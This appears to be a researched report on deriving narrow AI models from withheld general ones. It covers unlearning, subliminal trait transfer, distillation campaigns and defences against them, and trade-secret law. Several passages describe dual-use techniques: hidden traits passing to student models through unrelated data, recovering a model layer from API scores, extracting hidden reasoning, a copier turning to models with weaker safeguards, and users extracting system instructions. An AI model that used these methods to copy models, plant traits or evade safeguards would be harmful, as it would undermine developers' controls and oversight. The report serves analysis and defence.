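α sets how much of the old network to erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the network is completely random. The developer then repairs the damaged network by distilling the unlearned model into it. A higher α slows relearning, but the repair requires more computing. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80% as much computing to produce.

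The gains were less impressive on a real pretrained model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. The method made biology and hacking knowledge harder to recover, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by almost 5%, and some rival methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the main reason is that their resources limited them to distilling on 0.015% as much data as Google used for the original training. A large developer wouldn't have that limit. Unlearning followed by distillation is probably the best-supported way for a company that already owns a general model to make a narrower one, although the clearest results come from very small networks.

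### Building the model with removable parts

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by deciding before training where a model will store each subject. Shilov and colleagues reserved some parts of a 254-million-parameter network for biology and trained it on Wikipedia. Biology articles could change only the reserved parts, and the rest of the network had to learn other subjects without using those parts. Deleting them after training removed most of the model's knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after ordinary unlearning. Filtering biology out of the training data did about equally well, requiring 85 to 92 million tokens. Reserving parts of the network slowed training on other subjects by 6%.

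*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once, with a method called GRAM. The network has a shared core and a small additional module for each restricted subject, and the developer can switch modules on or off for each customer. One such model behaved roughly like five models trained separately on filtered data. In its account of the work, Anthropic reports that GRAM matched data filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but that nobody has tried it on a frontier model or in a production system.

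Training a model with modules that can be switched off would suit a developer that wants to keep the full model for its own staff and sell limited versions, because one training run produces all of them. But the shared core contains every subject that doesn't have its own module, so switching off all the modules leaves a general model with a few gaps. To get a contract-law model this way, a developer would have to put nearly every other subject into modules, and the published experiments don't come close to that.

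Shilov's method and GRAM require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. The researchers added new experts, trained the model to move its hazardous knowledge into them, and then removed them. On the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48 points and changed the MMLU score by less than three. Standard fine-tuning afterwards raised the WMDP-Bio score only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

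That last result shows that a developer can keep improving a model without undoing the removal, but it is less reassuring for a company that wants to hand over weights. In their procedure, the developer fine-tunes with the extra experts still attached, so that these absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns, and removes them just before release. A customer who receives the finished model doesn't have these experts, so the customer's own fine-tuning might recover more of that knowledge.

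### Abilities that pass through unrelated data

A student model distilled only from legal answers may learn more than law. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from data that doesn't mention it. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student becomes much more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model, but only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

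Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that skills, like harmless preferences such as a taste for cats, can pass from one model to another through unrelated training data. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teacher, to count letters in a list of words. They then collected its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, removed anything about letters or spelling, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In a similar experiment, answers from a teacher without the special training had no effect.

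Dubiński and colleagues also tested the student on predicting the output of a small random network, a skill it could not have encountered before. The student partly learned this skill, but only when trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Training on the teacher's text alone taught it only the right answer format. A company distilling its own model has those probabilities and would often want to use them, because they make distillation more efficient.

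How much a developer should worry depends on when the effect occurs, which researchers dispute. Nief and colleagues think it is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights and mostly vanished when they changed the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training but in only 13% without them, close to the 9% for a model without that training.

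Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they fine-tuned all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found it between unrelated models, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students picked up the preference more strongly than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. Between two different model families, only 14% did, typically by 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer at all from an OLMo model to a Qwen model. Although their results differ, the studies found that transfer is strongest when teacher and student share a starting point.

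This is consistent with what Lee and colleagues found about unlearning. A student that starts from the general model's weights may keep old abilities and pick up new ones from data unrelated to them. Both risks are much lower for a student that starts from random weights. But a company has good reason to start from the general model's weights, because that student can already read and reason. As a compromise, the company could look for the few tokens that carry the signal and leave them out of training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that found this mostly stops the transfer. None of these experiments shows a student recovering all of a teacher's abilities, but they do show that reading the training data is a poor way to check what a student has learned.

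### Measuring how much generality remains

Testing the finished model is a better check. The developer needs a set of tasks outside the model's field and three scores on them: one for the general model, one for the narrow derivative, and one for a control, meaning a model of similar size that never had the general model's wider abilities. The control is there because even an ignorant model gets some answers right. The share of general ability that remains is:

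(derivative − control) ÷ (general model − control)

Suppose the general model scores 80, the control 30 and the derivative 45. The general model is 50 points ahead of the control and the derivative is 15 ahead, so the derivative keeps 30% of the general model's lead. Now suppose the developer lightly fine-tunes both the derivative and the control on general material, and the derivative rises to 65 while the control stays at 30. The derivative is now 35 points ahead, which is 70% of the general model's lead. The fine-tuning didn't improve the control, so the derivative's extra 20 points must come from ability that was still in its weights.

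This is why the control has to go through the same retraining. If the control had risen to 60, the retrained derivative would be only five points ahead, and most of the derivative's improvement would be ordinary learning that anybody could get from any model.

The figure before retraining matters most when customers have hosted access and cannot fine-tune the model, because they can use only the abilities it already shows and any others they can draw out with clever prompts. Customers who get the weights can retrain the model without the developer knowing. For them, 70% is the more realistic figure, and a regulator that saw only the 30% would badly misjudge the product. A fine-tuning service, which OpenAI has offered for some models, falls between these two cases because customers can retrain the model, but the company keeps the weights and can inspect the training data.

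In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, the original Qwen model scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio. Its score fell to 44.1% after RMU, a common unlearning method, then rose to 78.3% after standard fine-tuning. The test has four choices per question, so guessing would get 25%. Counting only the score above 25%, the share remaining was 33% just after unlearning and 92% after fine-tuning.

Guessing may be too low a control, though. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on this test, so a model with no relevant knowledge could beat the unlearned model's 44.1%. With 46% as the control, the unlearned model would appear to have lost the ability completely, instead of keeping a third of it. The result after fine-tuning would barely change, with 87% of the ability back. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) says that a low score immediately after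 unlearning can reflect suppression instead of durable removal.

A few details could make the test too easy to pass. An average over many subjects can hide a serious exception, so the developer should report each subject separately. A legal model that had lost every non-legal skill except expert programming would have a low average and still be a good programming model. The tester should also try several types of retraining and report the worst result, as Lee and colleagues did. The report should state how much data and computing the retraining took, because "light" retraining could mean anything from a few minutes to a few days. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* worked well from supplied passages, so some of the tasks should include reference material.

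### Whether narrow models can match general ones

Building and testing a narrow model is worthwhile only if customers want it. In the viral-shell test from Anthropic's June 2026 announcement, general models beat models built for proteins, which is discouraging for specialised models. The general models had only their own reasoning to rely on, and they are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Anthropic used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. But Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. In Anthropic's drug-design work, Mythos 5 got its results by choosing and running specialised protein-design tools, so a general model can evidently still depend on some narrow ones.

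Several recent comparisons favour general models. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experimental evidence, four science models averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that strong general models gave the most correct answers about astronomy. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did worse on medical jargon than the general version.

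These results are weaker evidence against narrow models than they seem. The science test didn't separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size and training, so the general models may have done better because they were bigger. The medical model was a general model with extra medical training, much like GPT-Rosalind, and it kept its other abilities. The medical comparison is fairer because both versions were the same size, but it shows only that one course of medical training went wrong. It provides little evidence about models that are narrow from the start.

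The evidence in favour of specialised models comes mostly from well-defined tasks. To find medical text for their filter, Rathi and Radford built a classifier with 224 million parameters and trained it on a mixture rich in medical papers. It scored 0.894 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, against 0.812 for a general-purpose language model with 395 million parameters. They had also changed the network's design, so not all of the improvement came from specialisation. The cell-matching model that Mythos 5 trained is another small model that does well at one fixed task.

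Specialisation can help language models if it comes after general training. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) describes experiments that divide training into a shared stage and a later stage in which separate models specialise in different domains. At 2.7 billion parameters, splitting into 64 domains worked best, though 16 was nearly as good and more practical to run. This is consistent with the results of Michaud and colleagues, whose toy networks needed broad training before they could master a narrow skill. But a model made this way starts with general ability, which the developer would still have to remove.

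Michaud and colleagues suggest that whether a narrow model can be as strong as a general one depends on what general ability consists of. If a general model is good at many things because it has learned many separate skills, a developer should be able to transfer the ones a job needs into a smaller model and lose nothing important. If it relies on a single general method of reasoning, a narrow model of equal strength would need that method too, and so would not really be narrow. Current evidence fits a mixture of the two. Sorting cells or labelling medical words seems to need little general reasoning, while legal advice and scientific judgement probably need a lot.

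A company that withholds its general model has a somewhat easier task, because its products only have to beat the general models that customers can buy. A good legal model distilled from a much stronger private teacher could do that for a while. *ELBench* (2026), a comparison of models for education, gives some idea of how long. It included two education models that the researchers considered among the strongest available, and neither came first in either part of the education test. General models with no special training in education had matched or passed their scores within months of their release, through ordinary updates.

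## Measuring what outsiders can learn from the product

A legal model distilled from a private general model would lose its lead sooner if competitors could train on its answers. How much they could gain depends on whether the product reveals skill in its own field, the general model's broader ability, the general model's design, or only that something is possible.

### What leaks, and by which route

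*SODA* (2026) notes that an outsider who distils a company's model normally sees only the text it produces, not its probabilities or internal workings. The student model can therefore learn only from behaviour that the product exposes. A rival can ask Claude Fable to plan a project, debug a program and argue a legal point. The rival gets descriptions of flaws in code from Claude Security. One of OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts provides the solution to a problem that OpenAI chose, and the rival can't ask for another.

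Some evidence suggests that narrow answers teach only a narrow skill. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), researchers trained student models on worked answers from a specialist chemistry model. When they increased the number of examples from 50,000 to 360,000, scores on the copied tasks rose from 19.3 to 32.5. Scores on related tasks hardly changed, and scores on unrelated tasks fell slightly.

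A student model trained on a general model's answers can gain abilities outside the subjects those answers cover. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes in-house research in which distilling a frontier model helped a student towards dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the answers contained little about either. Anthropic explains that a model uses the same general reasoning for nearly every task, so a student that picks it up from programming answers can apply it elsewhere. A filter on biology questions therefore can't keep a gated model's general reasoning away from copiers. The chemistry result doesn't contradict Anthropic's explanation, because that student saw only one kind of task.

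Answers seldom reveal a model's design, but they have done so. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score:

scores = matrix × internal list

If the internal list has 2,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,000 independent ways, however large the vocabulary is. Anyone who collects enough sets of scores can count those ways to find the width of the network, then work out the matrix in an equivalent form. The attack relied on information about the scores that the API gave customers at the time, and OpenAI and Google restricted that information in response. The attack revealed part of the model's design but came nowhere near copying the model, since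 one layer is a small part of it.

Hiding the scores also makes distillation harder. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports tests with a 4-billion-parameter student that averaged 15.6% on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Training on the teacher's text raised this to 17.3%, while a method that used the teacher's token probabilities raised it to 32.8%. The comparison exaggerates the value of the probabilities, since the second method also let the student practise on its own attempts and the first gave it a fixed set of answers. Still, a company that sells hosted access has little reason to reveal these numbers. (Employees who leave and spies can reveal a design too, whatever the product shows.)

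The fact that something is possible is the hardest thing to hide. A rival that knows a method exists can fund the search for it with less fear of wasting money. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the model's reasoning hidden, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting the hidden reasoning, so R1 doesn't show how much a competitor could have achieved from the announcement alone. Finished results reveal what is possible as readily as any product does. OpenAI's manuscripts gave competitors almost nothing to train on, but showed them that a model could solve hundreds of open problems.

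### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

The most detailed public accounts of extraction come from Anthropic. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using software tools and carrying out long tasks, which Anthropic considers its most distinctive abilities.

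Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is typical, copying can begin within a day of a model's release, though the copied product arrives later because the student model still has to be trained.

The September report describes much larger campaigns, and adds Alibaba, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime to the list of companies.

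| Developer | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April 2026 |
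| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |

According to the September report, Anthropic had seen no extraction attempts against its restricted models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Vetting may have worked, or some attempts may have gone unnoticed, but this is also what one would expect if copiers target models they can easily access.

Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker safeguards. Withholding an ability therefore does little to contain it while a competitor's model, or the company's own older one, offers something close.

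### Doubts about the accusations

These figures come from Anthropic, which says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check those records. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American technology policy group, calls the numbers it repeats "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts". Anthropic also has an interest in the claims, since it has long supported tighter limits on chip exports to China and presented the February campaigns as a further reason for them.

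The three companies did not publicly answer the February accusations, according to the blog of AI CERTs, a training company. Many commentators were unsympathetic to Anthropic. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Lichtenberg also reported that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the three companies.

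In July, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had drawn on Fable. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by building a frontier model in 15 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. His count starts with Fable's return to the market and omits its first days on sale in June. Even with those days included, Moonshot could hardly have built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. It could have used them for some late fine-tuning, but Fable's contribution to K3 would then be much smaller.

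*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reports that outside researchers complained of a lack of evidence for the claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary accompanying CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

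In September, the American government repeated the accusations in stronger terms. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six firms and said that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish, but some of their dates conflict. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

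### How much the copying helps

The best independent estimate is in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article by a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3. It dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account as too few to matter. For Moonshot and MiniMax, it assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team used about 20 billion tokens of comparable material for one stage of training, so that much data could noticeably improve a model.

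Interconnects nevertheless doubts that extraction is crucial to the Chinese models' abilities. Raw answers are hard to use well, and researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly makes the student model worse. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which a competitor can't supply. This February assessment predates the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, so extraction may matter more now. Benchmarks can't show how much it matters, because they don't separate a company's own progress from what it copied.

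According to the article, a developer that came to see distillation as an extreme risk could also stop selling API access and offer its best models only inside its own products. The article predicted that no leading developer would do this soon, because an API is so basic to the business. By November, according to Mills's sources, people at two leading developers were discussing a similar step.

### How a student improves with more answers

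Laboratory experiments give a better idea of how many answers a copier needs, although they use much smaller models than the companies do. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), increasing the number of training examples from 16,500 to 88,900 raised the average score across five benchmarks from 71.8% to 79.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 77.9% to 80.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics. Both models made most of their gains before the last two increases in data, which each added half a point or less.

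The chemistry student was still improving at 360,000 examples, so there is no single number of examples beyond which copying stops helping. Training on more answers can even make a student worse. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that a Llama student did best with half of the available plain reasoning examples and a Mistral student with a quarter. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that on some logic puzzles, distillation barely helped and a stronger teacher gave no consistent advantage.

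A larger collection of outputs can also pass on traits that nobody meant to copy. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) finds that a student model may pick up a teacher model's hidden traits only once it has seen enough independent examples. Cloud and colleagues found this transfer of traits with lists of numbers. It was strongest between models with a shared starting point, which a rival normally wouldn't have, so it is a smaller worry here than when a company distils its own model.

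Short answers can be valuable too. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) used a larger model's choices between pairs of texts to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model to judge how educational a text is. The smaller model's prediction error fell from 0.307 with 20,000 comparisons to 0.245 with 200,000, and another 200,000 brought it only to 0.244. Although each comparison conveyed very little information, 200,000 were enough for the smaller model to reproduce the larger model's judgement about as well as it ever would.

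A product that gives reliable verdicts, such as a code scanner, is easier to copy than its short output suggests. According to Anthropic's February account, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers in order to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. A rival could likewise have its own model search a program for flaws, score the results against the scanner's list, and train the model on those scores. The rival's model would learn only the skill that the product sells, and the rival would learn nothing about how the scanner reasons.

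### What the answers would cost

A copier that bought its answers at the list price would pay the number of answers multiplied by the tokens in each and the price per token. Suppose it wanted 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each from Fable 5, which cost $50 per million output tokens:

16,000,000 × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

32,000 × $50 = $1.6 million

The second line uses 32,000 because 32 billion tokens is 32,000 million. The sum is an illustration, not an estimate of what the February campaigns paid, because they took place before Fable 5 existed and the 2,000 tokens are an assumption. It also leaves out the cost of the questions, the computers that train the student, and the staff who run the project.

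| Answers | Tokens in each | Total tokens | Cost at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 400 million | $20,000 |
| 16 million | 2,000 | 32 billion | $1.6 million |
| 16 million | 10,000 | 160 billion | $8 million |
| 16 million | 25,000 | 400 billion | $20 million |

The last two rows use the range of answer lengths from Interconnects. A large technology company can afford even $20 million, so price alone won't stop a determined rival from copying a general model. The first row uses the number of examples at which the text-judging student stopped improving. If a narrow product's skill is about that easy to learn, a small start-up could afford to copy it.

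A developer should therefore expect copiers to reproduce a popular narrow product's skill before long. It can still hope to protect whatever the product never displays. It could charge more per answer, but a price high enough to deter a copier who needs 200,000 answers would also drive away a law firm that needs as many. Limiting volume works better for products that honest customers use rarely. A drug company might want ten candidate molecules a year, which is too few to train much of a model.

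### Making the answers less useful for training

Developers can show less of the model's work, alter what they show, or refuse customers whom they suspect of copying.

The features that make a product useful and transparent often make it easy to copy, and the model's reasoning is the first thing to hide. Reasoning shows a student model the steps that lead to an answer, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* warns that extracting it can help others reproduce a model's abilities. Anthropic now shows customers summaries in place of Claude's full reasoning. Summaries help, but *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that students could still learn a fair amount from them. It also points out that a realistic copier would pick out the most instructive answers instead of training on all of them equally.

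Altering the answers is harder to do without hurting honest customers. For each word the model writes, antidistillation sampling uses a small stand-in for the copier's student model to estimate which words would teach it most. The method then steers the model towards other plausible words, with a setting that controls how strongly it does so. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), raising this setting degrades the copier's student faster than the model itself, but the text often contains visible noise and can collapse into long nonsensical repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) proposes training a small add-on in advance, which gives cleaner text and removes the need to run the stand-in for every answer. Even so, reasoning unnatural enough to hinder a student model is also less helpful to a person reading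 it.

A developer can also rewrite the model's answers before customers see them. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes having a second model paraphrase each answer, lightly or heavily, so that a copier trains on a noisier version of the original. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), two capable student models got worse when they trained on rewritten reasoning. Telling the original model to write in obscure technical language from the start left students within 3% of their usual accuracy.

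A developer could reserve the altered answers for suspected copiers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a system that switches on only when the developer judges a user to be illegitimate. It changes only the style of the reasoning and keeps the final answer correct. The American agencies similarly advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation. This selective approach protects most honest customers, but a customer the company wrongly suspects may get worse explanations without knowing why. A law firm or hospital might reasonably ask for a contract that forbids altering its answers.

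All these defences may also be weaker than tests suggest. After distillation, a copier can train the copy further with reinforcement learning, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the defences then lose much of their effect.

Anthropic reports better results from detecting and blocking copiers. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a drop of around 90 to 99% in the data that copiers harvest. The company measured "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, and the figure doesn't include what copiers learn from final answers.

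Even if a campaign the size of Alibaba's lost 99% of its exchanges, it would still have about 1.5 million, several times more than any student in these experiments used. That would be plenty to copy a narrow skill, but it might be too little to copy a general model's broad ability. Nobody has published an experiment large enough to test this.

Measures meant to stop outsiders from extracting a model's reasoning also affect honest customers. Anthropic's detectors wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). At a million requests a day, that would be fewer than 1,000 mistakes, but Anthropic may charge a customer for a blocked request even when the model gives no answer. Software developers can also no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation that contain Claude's reasoning as freely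 as before. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and offers other ways to make some of them. The restriction first covered only new API accounts, but it covers all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

A narrow product can avoid many of these drawbacks. People who use a general assistant often want to see its reasoning and redirect the conversation, whereas someone who scans code mainly wants an accurate list of flaws. The company can therefore hide the reasoning completely, give every answer in a set format, and watch for customers who submit far more code than they could plausibly own.

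Before launch, the company can also try to copy its own product. It would train student models on increasing numbers of the product's answers, let them choose the most useful ones and practise afterwards, and test them inside and outside the product's field. If the student models improve only inside the field, the company risks losing one product to copiers. If they also improve outside it, that would mean the product is passing on some of the general model's ability, and the company should restrict the answers further before selling it.

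## Protecting the withheld model as a trade secret

A rival can learn a narrow product's skill from its answers, but those answers don't contain the general model's weights or a description of how the developer trained it. The developer relies on its own security and on trade-secret law to keep these from rivals. The law requires no registration and protects a secret for as long as it stays secret, but the owner has no claim against a rival who discovers the same thing by honest means.

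### The legal test

In the United States, companies usually sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It covers information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner must prove misappropriation, which means that someone acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent, and knew or had reason to know that something was wrong. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breaking a duty of secrecy. A court can order the defendant to stop using the secret and to pay compensation, and can add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

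The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, uses much the same test. The secret must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, its secrecy must give it commercial value, and the holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The owner can also ask a court to keep goods off the European market if they benefit significantly from a stolen secret and the seller knew or should have known about the theft. It is unclear whether a model that customers only query over the internet counts as "goods".

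Neither law requires perfect security, but protection is very hard to regain once a secret becomes public. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court reversed an order against a man who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, because so many people had copied the program that it was probably no longer secret. If a thief posted a general model's weights online, the developer could still sue the thief but might have no claim against the thousands of people who downloaded them.

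### Weights, methods, data and instructions

Weights best fit the definition of a trade secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a post by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says that frontier weights and the private methods behind them comfortably qualify. Nobody can work out billions of numbers from a product's answers, and an exact copy is easy to recognise. Withholding the general model strengthens the claim because fewer people and computers need access to the file. A developer can license a narrow model's weights to a hospital under a confidentiality agreement and still keep them secret, but publishing them permanently ends that secrecy, including for any general ability the developer failed to remove.

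Training methods can also qualify in principle, including the order in which a company presents its data, how it designs rewards, and which experiments failed. A rival who knows about the failures can avoid repeating them, which makes them valuable. But the company has to tell the court exactly what the secret is, and an engineer's general skill can be hard to separate from an employer's private methods. For example, engineers are expected to know that large training runs tend to become unstable, but the setting that fixed the problem in one company's last run may be a secret, even though the engineer who found it will remember it.

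Whether training data can be a trade secret depends largely on what the company added. Web pages that anyone can read are not secret, but a particular selection of them can be, and so can examples that the company paid doctors or lawyers to write. Some laws now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, which reveals its general make-up but not individual examples.

Customers may also be able to extract some of the training data. Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment by researchers at Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia Law School, who fine-tuned models to expand plot summaries into full passages of a novel. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books that were not in the fine-tuning set. GPT-4o reproduced long passages by unrelated authors after being fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a narrow derivative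 could expose private training data in the same way.

System instructions have the weakest claim to trade secret protection. These are the directions a company puts before every customer's request, such as how to weigh medical evidence or when to refuse. They can contain real expertise, but users have often gotten models to reveal them, so a defendant could argue that they are readily discoverable. Anthropic also publishes the instructions for its own Claude apps. A company that wants to protect its instructions should at least forbid users to extract them and test whether the product reveals them.

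### What rivals may still do

A rival that builds an equally strong model through its own research breaks neither law, even if it arrives at the same method. This is probably the biggest limit on trade-secret protection for AI, since several companies are working on the same problems with similar chips and much of the same public research.

Reverse engineering, or taking a product apart to learn how it works, is also lawful for anyone who obtained the product properly. Hosting the model removes most of the risk of reverse engineering, because customers never have a copy to take apart. The risk returns when a narrow model runs on the customer's own computers, at least for whatever that model contains.

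Staff may change employers and take their skills with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids nearly all non-compete agreements, which forbid employees to work for a competitor after leaving. Since 2024, state law has also voided such agreements signed elsewhere. California courts will not block a job move on the grounds that the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets. Similarly, under the federal Act, a court may not stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows. Other places restrict employees more. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year.

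A Californian developer can stop a departing researcher from taking files and can sue if the researcher hands over a specific secret, but it can't prevent the researcher from immediately joining a competitor with several years of experience of which methods work.

A patent would let the company stop even rivals who discovered the same invention independently. But patents normally expire 20 years after filing, and the applicant has to explain the invention well enough for others to reproduce it. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, so patents are a poor fit for a company that wants to hide how its model works. American courts are also wary of patents on machine learning. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents that merely applied standard machine learning to a new kind of data.

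A developer that sells narrow derivatives can't long put off choosing between patents and secrecy. The Federal Circuit held in *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024) that selling a product made by a secret process can prevent the seller from patenting the process more than a year later. A company that sells the output of a private training method for more than a year may therefore have to rely on secrecy permanently. If a rival later patents the method, American law gives earlier commercial users a defence, but they must prove they were using the method at least a year before the rival filed.

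### Whether questions can be theft

Nobody yet knows whether distilling a rival's product through its API breaks trade-secret law. Beck Reed Riden found no published decision directly on point. The copier can argue that it paid for a public service, studied how it behaved and built a competitor, which looks like ordinary reverse engineering. The developer can reply that it sold only single answers, never the model, and that the copier used those answers to assemble something the developer had deliberately withheld.

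The developer's best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, which the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, decided in 2020. Compulife ran a database of life insurance prices and let anyone request a quote on its website. The defendants used a program that collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. No single quote was secret, but the court held that taking so many could still be improper, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". The court compared the mass collection to photographing a secret from the air.

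Compulife helps developers less than it first appears, because a model's answers are not pieces of its weights. Compulife's database consisted of quotes, so anyone who collected enough of them had a copy of a large part of it. A student model trained on millions of another model's answers ends up with different weights and, at best, similar behaviour. To rule for the developer, a court would have to accept that the model's general know-how is itself a secret, and that the copier acquired it without seeing it. A high volume of requests is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it was in Compulife, because honest companies send AI models millions of automated requests every day.

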